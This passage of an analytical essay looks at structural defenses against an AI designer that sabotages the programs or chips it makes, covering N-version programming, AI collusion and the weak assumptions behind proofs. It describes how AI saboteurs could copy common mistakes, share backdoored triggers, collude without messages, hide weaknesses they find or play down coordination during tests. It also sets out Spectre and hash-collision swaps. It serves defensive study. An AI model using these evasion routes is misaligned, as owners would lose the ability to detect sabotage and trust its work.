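Split manufacturing gives little protection if the AI system is the saboteur, but it can still be useful alongside a proof. Even if the AI system proves that its netlist meets a specification, a dishonest foundry could add something when it makes the chip. Splitting the manufacture makes this harder, provided the AI system cannot pass the layout to that foundry. If the AI system also produced the layout, it could position the components to reveal the hidden wiring to an accomplice.

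Chiplets offer another use for a trusted foundry. *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* (2026) describes an interposer that contains its own circuits for passing messages between chiplets. A trusted foundry can make the interposer with older technology, and the untrusted chiplets have no other way to communicate. This hardware version of the small trusted core doesn't depend on keeping the design secret. An AI system could design the chiplets while people designed the interposer. A chiplet could still give wrong answers through the channels it was allowed to use.

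Verifiable ASICs deal with wrong answers directly. Wahby and colleagues explicitly allow for a maliciously designed prover, so an AI system could design that fast chip without anyone having to understand it. People would still have to define the calculation, build the verifier and prepare its data, but they could use the same verifier for many different calculations. The verifier could even run on a processor made before hardware Trojans became a concern.

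Zebra also prevents a kind of leak that a proof about a program can allow. The malicious signing program in the previous section could leak a key through its choice among many valid signatures. Zebra handles calculations that have exactly one right answer for each input, so the prover cannot hide a message in its choice of answer. The prover might still send signals through its timing or by refusing to answer, and the verifier's designers would have to block those too.

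## Having the artifact made several times and comparing the results

Zebra can check an untrusted chip's answers because the chip mostly does simple arithmetic. For other software, advocates of redundancy suggest having several designers write the same program separately. The owner then runs all the versions on the same inputs and compares their outputs, which doesn't require understanding any of the programs. If a saboteur makes one version misbehave on a secret input, the others should still handle that input correctly, and the disagreement will reveal that something is wrong.

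This method is called N-version programming, where N is the number of versions. Algirdas Avizienis and Liming Chen proposed it in the 1970s to protect against accidental bugs. Engineers already protected hardware by running three copies of a component and taking a majority vote. Copies of a program all contain the same bugs, so programmers have to write each version from scratch.

### Voting or stopping

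Suppose that each of three versions fails on a fraction *p* of inputs, and that the failures are independent, so one version's failure does not make another's more likely. A majority vote fails when at least two versions fail:

- Exactly two fail with probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*), because there are three possible pairs and the remaining version must be right.
- All three fail with probability *p*³.

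These add up to 3*p*² − 2*p*³. If *p* is 0.001, a single version would fail once in 1,000 inputs, while the vote would fail about once in 334,000.

The owner can also make the system stop whenever the outputs differ. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes two early examples. On the Airbus A310, two programs control the slats and flaps on the wings, and the system disconnects if their outputs differ by more than a set amount. Swedish State Railways ran two programs for its signals around Gothenburg and turned the lights red if they disagreed.

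With three versions and this stopping rule, a wrong output gets through only if all three fail in the same way. If *p* is 0.001 and failures are independent, that happens at most once in a billion inputs. But the system also stops whenever any version fails, which happens about once in 334 inputs.

The choice between voting and stopping on disagreement matters more when a designer may be a saboteur. Voting among three versions protects against one saboteur, but not against two who have planned the same wrong answer to the same input. If the system stops whenever versions disagree, one honest version is enough, provided it gets that input right, but a single saboteur can then halt the system at will. This may be tolerable for trains, which are safe when stopped, but an aircraft has to keep flying. Airbus dealt with this by having its flight control computers work in pairs. If the two computers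 in a pair disagree, that pair shuts down and another takes over (Bishop, 1995, *Review of Software Design Diversity*).

Stopping when versions disagree also requires fewer versions than following the majority. If each version has a 90 percent chance of being faultless, Bishop calculates that three versions have a 97 percent chance of containing a faultless majority. Two versions have a 99 percent chance of containing at least one faultless version.

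### Twenty-seven programs for one task

All these figures depend on the versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested this by having 27 students at two American universities write the same program without discussing it. The program used simulated radar data to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. It evaluated 15 conditions, most of them geometric, and produced 241 yes-or-no results for each input. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before entering the experiment.

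Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million random inputs and compared the results with a 28th program they had good reason to trust. Six versions never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1 percent of the inputs.

Knight and Leveson used each version's failure rate to calculate how often at least two would fail on the same input by chance. If *P*₀ is the probability that no version fails on a given input and *P*₁ the probability that exactly one does, the probability of a coincident failure is 1 − *P*₀ − *P*₁, or about 126 inputs in a million. The actual number was 1,255, and on two of those inputs eight versions failed.

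Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact mathematics but not on a computer that rounds its numbers. More than one student tested whether three points lie on a line by checking for an angle of zero, and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also means a straight line. Students at both universities made these mistakes, so one teacher or classroom was not the source.

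Avizienis and several former students argued that Knight and Leveson had studied a "casual programming process" with "classroom programmers", and that the experiment's small task, weak testing and lack of development standards explained its result. They also cited their own experiment at UCLA, in which six teams wrote a flight-control program in six languages and few of the faults were identical.

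Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They noted that their versions were more reliable than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates. The six-language study had counted identical faults but, as far as they could find, had not tested whether failures were independent, and different faults can still make two programs fail on the same input. The UCLA specification had also prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the teams less room to differ. When a group of NASA researchers that included John Kelly, one of the critics, ran a similar test on 20 other programs, they too found that failures were not independent.

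Knight and Leveson clearly had the better evidence on the narrow question of independence. They had claimed only that people should not calculate the reliability of N-version programming as if failures were independent, not that the method was useless. Later experiments support this view. Bishop reports that voting among three versions cut the average failure rate by a factor of about 4 in the NASA experiment and about 13 in a later one with better quality control. These gains are worthwhile, but far smaller than the factor of 334 in the calculation above.

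One critic, Mark Joseph, objected that Knight and Leveson counted a vote as failed whenever most versions failed, even if their wrong answers differed. They replied that a system that gives no answer has failed too. That is true of an aircraft's controls, but an owner who fears sabotage would much rather get no answer than a false one, and two saboteurs who choose different wrong answers will expose each other by disagreeing.

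### Why separate designers fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained why even completely isolated teams should not expect independent failures. Let θ(*x*) be the probability that a randomly chosen team's program fails on input *x*. It is high for difficult inputs and low for easy ones. In the notation of Salako and Strigini (2013), in *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?*, the chance that two separately written programs both fail on a random input is

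E[θ]² + Var(θ).

Here E[θ] is the average difficulty and Var(θ) is the variance in difficulty between inputs. If failures were independent, only the E[θ]² term would remain. The variance is zero only if every input is equally difficult, which is almost never true.

Suppose that 99 percent of inputs are so easy that nobody gets them wrong, and that a program has a 10 percent chance of failing on each of the rest. Its average failure rate is still 0.001. But two programs will both fail once in 10,000 inputs, not once in a million. To find the failure rate of a three-way vote, replace *p* with θ(*x*) in the voting formula and average over all inputs:

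0.01 × (3 × 0.1² − 2 × 0.1³) = 0.00028.

The vote now fails about once in 3,600 inputs instead of once in 334,000.

Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller later showed that the correlation can also be negative. If teams use different methods, the inputs that are difficult for one may be easy for another, and the versions may then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. Bishop describes two faults that never coincided because one produced only a wrong "yes" and the other only a wrong "no". A project manager can therefore try to make joint failures less likely by requiring different algorithms, though this helps only if the algorithms have different weak points.

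Separate teams may also make the same wrong guess when a specification is ambiguous or incomplete. In one German experiment on a reactor shutdown program, only 12 of the 104 faults came from the specification, but these were much harder to remove. Of the 18 faults that remained after acceptance testing, 10 were related to the specification.

Even unrelated faults can cause coincident failures. Suppose a program raises an alarm if any of five conditions is true, and two versions each evaluate a different condition wrongly. If any of the other three conditions is true, both versions raise the alarm anyway and the mistakes stay hidden. The mistakes can affect the output only when those three are false, so the two versions tend to fail on the same inputs. Bishop points out that the missile program combines many conditions this way and may be close to a worst case. Results from it therefore may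 not apply to software in general.

### Versions written by AI

Until recently, few organizations could afford to write a program several times. AI systems have made this cheap, and in 2026 two groups tested whether the resulting versions fail independently.

In June 2026, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the missile experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They gave the original specification to coding agents, which are AI systems that can write, run and correct programs. They asked for 69 versions, using 23 models from several developers and three programming languages, and 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests.

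| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Versions tested | 27 | 48 |
| Versions that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Failures of the worst version, per million inputs | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Inputs on which at least two versions failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected if failures were independent | About 126 | About 115 |

The agents' much lower ratio of actual to expected coincidences is misleading, because their worst version failed so often that it accounts for most of the 115 coincidences expected by chance. Among the 17 versions written in Rust, about 5 coincidences were expected by chance, but 419 occurred.

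Ron and colleagues then simulated a majority vote for all 17,296 possible groups of three versions. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single version to 131 for a group, and 11,844 groups never failed. The researchers call this the strongest evidence to date that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

The details make this less impressive. The worst version produced more than half of all individual failures, and any two better versions could outvote it. Of the groups that never failed, 10,296 contained at least two flawless versions and so could not have failed. Only 1,548 of the other 7,000 groups never failed. The groups that failed averaged about 416 failures, and none had more than 419. In nearly all of these groups, it seems, two or more versions shared the same mistake, which voting could not correct.

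That mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many versions calculated the circle that passes through all three points. When the points lie almost in a line, this circle can be enormous, even though a much smaller one would contain them. Changing the language or the developer often made no difference. In 81 of the 146 pairs of faulty versions written in different languages, both versions failed on exactly the same inputs.

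Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. They do identify an ambiguity about how to compare angles, but the circle mistake looks more like a wrong solution to a clearly stated problem, similar to the students' mistakes of 1986.

A larger study in July supports this reading, because it used programming-contest problems with precise specifications. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models solve 224 problems in five programming languages. They counted a program, or a group of programs taking a majority vote, as reliable on a problem only if it passed every test. Average reliability rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for groups of three and 0.91 for groups of five. This gain was 44 percent of what independent failures would have given.

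The choice of models mattered most. Groups of five programs from the same model achieved only 24 percent of the possible gain, while the best-matched pair of models reached 69 percent. Using different programming languages helped a little, and asking a model for an unconventional solution hardly helped. Stronger models tended to make mistakes that other models did not, but each still repeated its own mistakes across programs.

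Shared training probably explains part of this. AI models learn from much of the same public text and code, and some descend from the same earlier models. Neither study separated the effect of shared training from the difficulty of the problems, which would cause errors even among programmers with nothing in common. Nogueira and colleagues also found that programs could look more diverse than they were. In one problem, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same underlying fault. Those programs relied on overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, and ignored how the values in it were arranged.

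No combination of models did better than the best single model, which was reliable 98 percent of the time. An owner worried only about accidents might therefore use that model alone, but one who fears sabotage has a reason to run other versions too, because otherwise there is no second result to compare with the first.

### From accidents to sabotage

All these experiments measured honest mistakes. Deliberate flaws could be either much less correlated or much more.

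If saboteurs are unconnected, comparison should work better against them than against accidental errors. Honest programmers make mistakes on the same inputs because those inputs are difficult for all of them, but a saboteur usually wants a trigger that nobody else will find by accident. If two saboteurs each pick one trigger at random from 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, the chance that they pick the same one is about 1 in 18 quintillion. If the triggers differ, the first use of either one would make the outputs disagree. The owner must compare the outputs before acting on them, because a later comparison may come too late to prevent the damage.

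A well-informed saboteur can avoid this by imitating a common mistake. A saboteur who expects the other designers to get the circle wrong can make the same mistake on purpose. The versions will then agree on a wrong answer even though only one designer is dishonest, so stopping on disagreement does not help. The saboteur cannot choose the trigger freely, but a designer far more skilled than the others may know many mistakes they are likely to make.

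Saboteurs can also share a trigger, possibly without communicating. An attacker who tampers with a model's training data can give every copy of the model the same backdoor. Even without such an attacker, a copy sabotaging a program could try to predict which trigger another copy would choose. Two copies that reason alike may choose the same obvious one, such as a famous number or the date of a particular event.

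Extra versions add no protection if copies of the same model make them all. Suppose each model has a 1 percent chance of being a saboteur. The chance that three unrelated models are all saboteurs is one in a million. The chance that three copies of one model are all saboteurs is still 1 percent.

The owner's best protection against a conspiracy among AI systems may be a version written by a person. It can be slow and simple, because it only has to give the right answers. With the stopping rule, it can expose any number of AI-written versions, except on inputs where it makes the same mistake. A human-written version is impossible for tasks that no person can program, which are also the tasks for which people would most want a superhuman designer.

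### Whether AI systems would collude

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argues that people can get trustworthy answers from groups of superhuman AI systems even if they don't trust any of them individually. The later essay *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* adapts the argument and lists conditions that make collusion difficult:

- Many systems would have to take part.
- The plan fails if even one of them refuses.
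- The systems have different histories and conflicting objectives.
- They can communicate only through a few limited channels.
- Each makes a single decision, with little chance to observe what the others do.
- They don't know enough about their situation to plan around it.

Developers have practical reasons to create most of these conditions anyway. They might ask several different systems for proposals and several others for criticism, since this tends to improve the answers. Any one critic could then expose a deception. The essay claims only that people can arrange a group so that collusion fails, so other groups might still collude easily.

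A simple calculation shows why these conditions might deter a saboteur. Suppose the system stops on any disagreement, so that a false answer gets through only if every version gives it. A designer gains *G* if the sabotage works and loses *L* if someone discovers it. If *q* is the chance that all the others give the same false answer, sabotage pays only when

*qG* > (1 − *q*)*L*.

If the gain is ten times the loss, sabotage is worthwhile only when *q* is above 1/11, or about 9 percent. With five versions, if each of the other four makers independently has a 50 percent chance of joining in, the chance that all four do, *q*, is about 6 percent, so an honest answer is the better choice. If the gain is 100 times the loss, the owner needs eight versions to keep an honest answer the better choice.

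Critics reply that the chances would not be independent. If several systems far more intelligent than people would all gain more by cooperating than by informing on one another, they would look for a way to cooperate. They might cooperate without exchanging a message, by predicting one another's decisions, and people who cannot follow their reasoning could not rule this out. In the calculation, *q* would then be close to 1 no matter how many versions there were. Two systems with exactly opposite goals would have no reason to cooperate, but developers do not know how to set an AI system's goals that precisely.

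The critics' case is strongest for copies of one model. Copies have the same training and are likely to have the same goals, so most of the conditions that discourage collusion are missing. The owner can keep them from communicating, but this only blocks plans that depend on new information. All copies of a model should therefore count as one designer in the comparison, even if they receive different instructions.

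There is little evidence either way for models from different developers. Nogueira and colleagues found that different models make somewhat different mistakes, but this is weak evidence about whether they would deliberately choose the same trigger. The hardest condition to maintain is probably that designers don't know others have the same task, since a superhuman designer could easily guess this from a self-contained programming task with a strict output format.

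### Which artifacts people can compare

Comparison works best when each input has only one right output. A program that sorts a list or calculates a tax bill meets this requirement. So does a compiler that always produces the same output from the same source, which is why diverse double-compiling can compare files bit for bit. A proof checker also meets it, because it either accepts or rejects a proof.

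Comparing results is harder when several outputs are acceptable. Nogueira and colleagues left out six problems for this reason. Bishop gives the example of two trains approaching the same stretch of track. A program can stop either one, so two correct programs may disagree. Even calculations with decimals can differ slightly because of rounding, and a small difference may lead two programs to opposite decisions.

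When correct versions give different results, engineers can make the specification stricter, for example by requiring that the train with the lower number always stops. They can also accept small numerical differences, although a saboteur can hide small errors within that margin. In larger programs, they can require all versions to agree on certain intermediate results before continuing. But every added rule makes the versions more alike, and may make their mistakes more alike too.

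Direct comparison fails for open-ended designs. Five AI systems asked to design a bridge will produce five different bridges, and comparing them will not show which one has a joint that will crack. The owner can instead pick one design and ask the other systems narrower questions with one right answer, such as how much load a particular joint will carry, but then the owner has to know which questions to ask. The other systems could suggest questions, but someone would have to judge whether the objections behind them were sound, which brings back the skill gap.

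Comparing the versions also checks only their outputs, so the owner still has to confine each version to keep it from leaking data. The program that compares the outputs is part of the trusted computing base, but it can be short enough for people to write and check themselves.

### How to test whether AI saboteurs act independently

Researchers could adapt Knight and Leveson's method to deliberate flaws. Random tests would almost never find a well-hidden trigger, so the designers would have to disclose their triggers to the researchers:

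1. Choose several dozen programming tasks with one right output for each input and a very large number of possible inputs.
2. Ask models from different developers, and several copies of each model, to write every program with a hidden flaw. Tell them that others have received the same instructions, and that a false answer will succeed only if all the versions agree on it. Do not let them communicate.
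3. Have each designer record its trigger and the false answer in a file that the other designers cannot see.
4. Run every version on every trigger, and count how often another version gives the same false answer.
5. Repeat the test with honest versions, to find out how often an accidental mistake matches a planted one.

Unrelated designers who pick rare triggers at random should almost never match, so even a few matches beyond the honest baseline would be strong evidence of coordination. Comparing copies of one model with models from different developers would show how much diversity helps. To see which of Drexler's conditions matter, the researchers could also avoid telling designers that other versions exist, or give each designer a different description of the task.

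Repeating the experiment with successive generations of models would be especially useful. If different models matched more often as they became more capable, the critics' prediction would look much more likely, and owners could not safely assume that good results from today's models would hold for a superhuman designer.

The experiment would settle the question only for models that try their best to coordinate. A model that intended to sabotage later programs would have a reason to choose mismatched triggers during the test, so that people kept relying on comparison.

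## The case that a superhuman designer would get around every structure

If AI models hid their ability to coordinate until people relied on comparing their programs, the comparison would fail because it assumes that the models act independently. Skeptics expect a superhuman designer to find a similar weakness in every structural defense. They argue that a defense only moves trust from the artifact to an assumption about hardware, mathematics or people, which the designer can then attack.

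### The argument step by step

The skeptics' argument has four premises:

1. Every structural defense works only if certain assumptions are true.
2. People choose those assumptions, and believe them because of what people know and what people have tried and failed to break.
3. Some of these assumptions are false in ways that nobody has noticed.
4. A sufficiently capable designer can find a false assumption behind any given defense and exploit it through the artifact.

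It follows that a sufficiently capable designer can get around any structural defense.

Few engineers would dispute premises 1 and 2. Much of the support for the other two comes from writing on what happens when one agent is far more intelligent than another. In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) calls an agent uncontainable when people cannot hold all its possible strategies in their minds. For example, a chess novice cannot imagine everything a strong program might do.

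A related article, *strong uncontainability*, describes a more worrying case. Someone from the 10th century who wanted to cool a house might think of diverting a stream through the living room, but not of building an air conditioner. Even if they saw the exact blueprint for one, they would not expect it to work, because they would not know how pressure affects temperature. A designer with a similar advantage over its reviewers could show them the whole sabotaged design, and they would see no reason to expect harm.

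The same article gives reasons to doubt that this applies everywhere. No agent, however intelligent, can beat a competent player at tic-tac-toe. It also shouldn't be able to turn lead into gold with ordinary chemicals, because people know the rules of chemistry very precisely. So premise 3 is more plausible for some assumptions than for others. But Yudkowsky points out that even a tic-tac-toe program runs on a physical computer. If the program could use the computer's transistors as a radio, it could bribe a bystander to attack its opponent.

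Premise 4 also claims more than premise 3 supports. Even if some assumptions are false, some defenses may have no false assumption that the designer can exploit. Suppose a defense depends on ten independent assumptions, and each has a 2 percent chance of being false in an exploitable way. The chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 percent. If an owner uses two such defenses that share no assumptions, and either is enough to stop the sabotage, the chance that both fail is about 3 percent. But if the chance for each assumption is 50 percent, both defenses will almost certainly fail. Much of the disagreement is about the chance for each assumption, which nobody knows how to estimate for a superhuman designer.

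### Leaking and covering too little

Skeptics often make two claims that need different evidence. One is that a capable designer can do what a structural defense is meant to prevent. The other is that structural defenses cover too little of what matters, even if they never fail.

The second claim is common among critics of formal verification for AI safety. They point out that proofs are about symbols, not the physical world. For example, engineers used a formal tool to check the landing computer of the Perseverance Mars rover. The check ruled out certain design errors, but it did not cover the physical process of landing or a defective transistor in the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes only about 20 percent of the risk to software.

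Safety is even harder to prove in biology. Tegmark and Omohundro want DNA synthesis machines to make only sequences that have been proven safe. Such a proof would need a mathematical model of what a new virus does to the human body. In 2022, simulating 20 minutes in the life of one of the simplest living cells was near the limit of what researchers could do. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, compares what these proposals require to a thousand years of progress in microbiology. The speaker welcomes formally verified software but does not think it can replace other work on AI safety.

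Supporters reply that a dangerous AI system would probably gain much of its power by breaking into computers, so secure software would block an important route. Critics answer that an attacker would target unsecured computers instead. There are plenty of these, including old devices that no longer receive updates.

The critics seem right that no structural defense available today covers everything a powerful AI system might do. This matters much less to an owner who wants one trustworthy compiler or file converter and mainly needs to know whether sabotage can get past the defense.

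### How Rowhammer changes memory that a program never touches

The first seL4 proof was finished in 2009. Five years later, Yoongu Kim and colleagues published the Rowhammer attack, which breaks one of the assumptions behind that proof.

A memory chip stores bits as small electric charges arranged in rows. The charges leak, so the chip restores each row about every 64 milliseconds. Reading a row slightly disturbs the charges in the rows next to it. This is normally harmless, but a program that reads the same row many thousands of times before the chip restores the neighboring rows can flip bits in them. Kim and colleagues produced such errors in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested.

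In 2015 Google researchers took over Linux computers using Rowhammer, a way of flipping bits in memory. Their program filled much of the memory with page tables, which control what memory each program may use. It then flipped bits until one of its own page-table entries pointed to another page table. After that, the program could change its own permissions and reach any part of memory.

seL4 relies on the same kind of tables, and Heiser writes that if someone can make the hardware misbehave in this way, "all bets are off".

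Memory makers responded with chips that detect heavily used rows and refresh their neighbors early. In 2020 researchers found patterns of reads that got past this protection in 13 of the 42 newer modules they tested. Human researchers found these attacks, so a superhuman designer would very likely find more.

### How Spectre leaks data without breaking the rules

Unlike Rowhammer, Spectre, which researchers disclosed in January 2018, works without causing a hardware fault. It exploits speculative execution, in which a processor predicts what a program will do next and starts that work early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results.

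Suppose a program looks up entries in a list, and always checks first that the requested position is inside the list. An attacker can sometimes get around the check as follows:

1. The attacker requests many valid positions, so the processor learns to expect the check to succeed.
2. The attacker then requests a position far beyond the end of the list, where the program keeps a secret.
3. Before the check finishes, the processor reads one byte of the secret. Suppose its value is 83. The program's next instruction uses this value to choose among 256 places in memory, so the processor reads place 83.
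4. The check fails and the processor discards its work. But a copy of place 83 remains in the cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data.
5. The attacker measures how long it takes to read each of the 256 places. Place 83 is the fastest, so the secret byte must be 83.

A proof that the program never reads beyond the end of its list would still be valid, because by the rules of the processor's instruction set, the forbidden read never happened. Heiser explains that instruction sets leave out timing on purpose, so a proof that uses one as its model of the processor cannot rule out leaks through timing. A dishonest designer could therefore deliver a program containing this pattern, along with a correct proof that the program stays within its limits.

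The seL4 proofs leave out timing too, and the seL4 Foundation says that people have to deal with such leaks by measurement.

### The seL4 group's answer

Heiser and other researchers around seL4 have proposed a mechanism called time protection. An ordinary kernel stops programs from reading one another's memory. With time protection, it also stops them from affecting one another's speed, because a program cannot learn a secret from timing if the secret never changes the timing. The kernel does four main things:

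- It clears the processor's small caches and its record of past guesses whenever it switches to a program from another security group.
- It gives each group a separate part of the larger cache that they share.
- It gives each group its own copy of the kernel's code, since shared code can also reveal what another group has been doing.
- It makes every switch take the same amount of time, so that the clearing itself reveals nothing.

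The group built time protection into an experimental version of seL4 and tested it on Intel and Arm processors in 2019. It closed most of the leaks they measured, but not all, because the kernel could not clear everything on some processors. Researchers later added an instruction for this purpose to an open-source RISC-V processor. Time protection does not stop two programs on different processor cores from signaling to each other by competing for the connection to memory. It also does not stop a program from leaking its own secrets to someone it is supposed to answer.

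In 2023 members of the group published a machine-checked proof that time protection works in a general model of an operating system, but the proof does not cover seL4's own code. In March 2026 Heiser still described the work on timing leaks as in progress. seL4 already runs in national security systems and in NIO electric cars, but its proofs do not rule out timing leaks in any of them.

Even a finished proof would depend on the processor clearing everything that affects timing. Skeptics can fairly say that this shifts trust again, to the processor's maker. But this assumption is much narrower than "the hardware never leaks", and engineers can test it by trying to send signals between programs.

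### Two mathematical assumptions that AI refuted

Some defenses also assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve. For many such problems, the main evidence of this is that capable people have tried for decades and failed. Their failure is weak evidence about what a much more capable designer could do.

In October 2026, Alman and Vassilevska Williams refuted two central assumptions of this kind in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP via Triangles in Sparse Lopsided Graphs*. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list of *n* add up to zero. The textbook method takes about *n*² steps, and the 3SUM hypothesis was that no method could reduce the exponent. The new method takes about *n*¹·⁹⁹⁹² steps. For the all-pairs shortest paths problem, which asks for the shortest route between every two points in a network, they reduced the exponent from 3 to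 2.9995.

Anthropic's Claude discovered the algorithm behind both results and checked the paper's main results in the proof assistant Lean. The algorithm adapts a method for multiplying matrices that Don Coppersmith published in 1982. The two human authors had tried similar approaches with other formulas, without success. The ideas behind the algorithm had been public for more than 40 years, but nobody had combined them.

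This supports premise 3, because researchers had used these hypotheses to argue that dozens of other problems were hard, and many of those arguments failed at the same time. But the practical effect is tiny. For a list of a million numbers, the new exponent saves about 1 percent of the steps, before counting any extra work the method needs. None of the structural defenses described so far depends on either hypothesis. A third major hypothesis in the same field, about how quickly a computer can decide whether a set of clauses can all be true, has not been refuted.

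The result also does not fit the air-conditioner example very well, because once Claude had found the algorithm, Alman and Vassilevska Williams could understand, simplify and improve it.

### What is public about the weaknesses in cryptography

Cryptography matters more directly to structural defenses. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described two attacks found with Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. The other was a new attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data with a shared key. Neither affected any system in use.

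The next findings did. On December 2, 2026, a joint statement from ONCD, NSA, and CISA, the US government's main cybersecurity offices, reported that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. It added that these did not pose an "immediate and widespread threat". Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that each had found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They disclosed that:

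- The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed.
- They do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers.
- They have nothing to do with Anthropic's recent papers on lattices, the mathematical structures behind those standards.

The companies did not disclose their methods, which algorithms were affected, or the exact dates of the discoveries, and they gave no estimate of what an attack would cost.

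Outside experts have tried to work out the rest. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers that the weaknesses affect 256-bit elliptic curves, which are widely used for signatures and encrypted connections. The NSA's list of algorithms to look for includes these curves but leaves out RSA, an older method. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because the NSA already preferred the same alternatives in its earlier guidance. According to Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the security expert Bruce Schneier has heard from a reliable source that P-256, one of these curves, is broken. Schneier warns that cryptographers use "broken" differently from most people. They may call a method broken if an attack takes 2¹⁰⁰ steps instead of the expected 2¹²⁸, though nobody could carry out either attack.

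The NSA's list, as Valsorda quotes it, covers key exchange, signatures and certificates but not hash functions, so there is no public sign that the discoveries affect hashes.

### Which defenses would suffer

A digital signature lets anyone check that a file came from the holder of a secret key. If attackers could forge signatures, some structural defenses would suffer much more than others:

| Defense | Where it needs hashes or signatures | Effect of forged signatures |
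|---|---|---|
| Reproducible builds | Hashes to compare files, signatures on rebuilders' reports | An attacker could fake reports, but people could still rebuild the software themselves |
| Diverse double-compiling | Nowhere, if testers compare whole files | None |
| Confinement by seL4 | Not for confinement itself, but often for startup code and outside commands | An attacker could replace the kernel at startup or send false commands |
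| Machine-checked proofs | Not for checking the proof | None, unless the attacker replaces the checker |
| Split manufacturing | Not for hiding the wiring | None |
| Redundant versions | Not for comparing outputs | None, unless the attacker replaces a version |

Software updates are a weak point for all of these structures. Hurst notes that if attackers could forge today's elliptic-curve signatures, they could sign a software update. Such an update could replace a proof checker or the program that compares outputs.

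A dishonest designer would have an advantage over other attackers in exploiting a broken hash function. An outsider who wants to replace an existing file has to make another file with the same hash, which should take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts for a 256-bit hash. A designer who writes both a harmless file and a harmful one needs only to find some pair with the same hash, which should take about 2¹²⁸ attempts. The designer could then submit the harmless file for review and deliver the harmful one. Owners would notice the swap if they kept the reviewed file and compared every bit of it with the delivered one.

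### Listing, testing and replacing assumptions

Supporters of structural defenses accept that a proof moves trust from the code to the proof's assumptions. They consider this progress because people can list those assumptions, whereas nobody can list everything that might be wrong with a million lines of code. The seL4 Foundation advises anyone worried about its proofs to worry about the assumptions first. Researchers can then remove some of them. The seL4 team has proved an earlier version of the startup code correct, and other groups have verified handwritten assembly code. The Foundation says that all of its specific assumptions about low-level code could in theory be removed, but some assumptions about the physical world will always remain.

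But a list of assumptions helps only if each one is specific enough to test. The assumption that "the hardware works correctly" covered Rowhammer, but it would not have led anyone to try reading one row of memory thousands of times.

AI can help people test assumptions too. Anthropic and OpenAI argue that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and that cryptography earns trust by surviving repeated attacks. This worked in 2026 because the companies learned what their models had found. A model that intended sabotage could hide a weakness it found, and people would take the lack of a reported weakness as evidence that the assumption was sound. Owners would need other systems, preferably from unrelated developers, to test the same assumptions.

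When an assumption fails, people can often replace it. The post-quantum standards were ready before the discoveries of 2026, and Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems to them in the first half of 2027. Others may take much longer. Hurst recalls that US agencies had a December 2009 deadline for signing their internet domain records, and some federal domains are still unsigned. He advises buyers to ask, before they buy a device, how they could change the algorithm it uses to check its own software, because the change may require replacing the circuit board.

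Supporters also argue that one failed assumption does not restore the designer's full freedom. A Spectre attack can read secrets but cannot change data, so seL4's integrity guarantee still holds. A forged signature does not make an invalid proof valid. This argument is weaker for Rowhammer, where flipping a single bit in a page table can be enough to take over the machine.

The replies are strongest when people understand an assumption well and can replace it before a designer exploits it. The skeptics are more convincing about complicated physical devices. Neither side has shown that its best examples are typical.

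### What remains in dispute

Proof checkers are an important test because, much like tic-tac-toe, they have a few fixed rules and one right answer. If people can contain a superhuman designer anywhere, they should be able to do it there. But a checker is also a program, and the designer would write every line it reads, so one soundness bug could let the designer prove any statement, true or false.

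Even a perfect checker cannot detect that people specified the wrong thing. Green (2026), in *some notes about anthropics new results*, makes this point about AI discoveries in cryptography. Computer-checked proofs can help confirm these discoveries, but the result depends heavily on the wording of the theorem, which often only a human expert can judge.

For some artifacts, nobody can write a specification. An owner can list the assumptions behind a proof about a file converter, but nobody has stated precisely what a trained AI model must never do. Until someone states such a guarantee, it does not help to reply that people can list, test and replace the assumptions behind it.

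## Whether a proof checker can withstand a superhuman opponent

A single soundness bug could defeat a proof checker, because in ordinary logic a contradiction implies every statement. A designer who could prove that 0 = 1 could also prove that any program meets any specification. Honest users might use the checker for decades without encountering the bug, but a saboteur would search for it.

### The kernel of a proof assistant

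Lean, Rocq and Isabelle are proof assistants, large programs that help people and AI systems write formal proofs. Most of their code can be wrong without harm, because only a small part called the kernel determines whether a proof is valid. In Isabelle, a theorem is a protected kind of data that only the kernel can create, so other code must call the kernel for each step. In Lean, the rest of the system produces the complete proof in a simple formal language, and the kernel then checks it.

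Lean's design also lets anyone export a finished proof and check it again with a kernel that somebody else wrote. The main independent checker is Nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in fewer than 5,000 lines of Rust. The kernel of HOL Light, a proof assistant with a simpler logic, has only about 400 lines.

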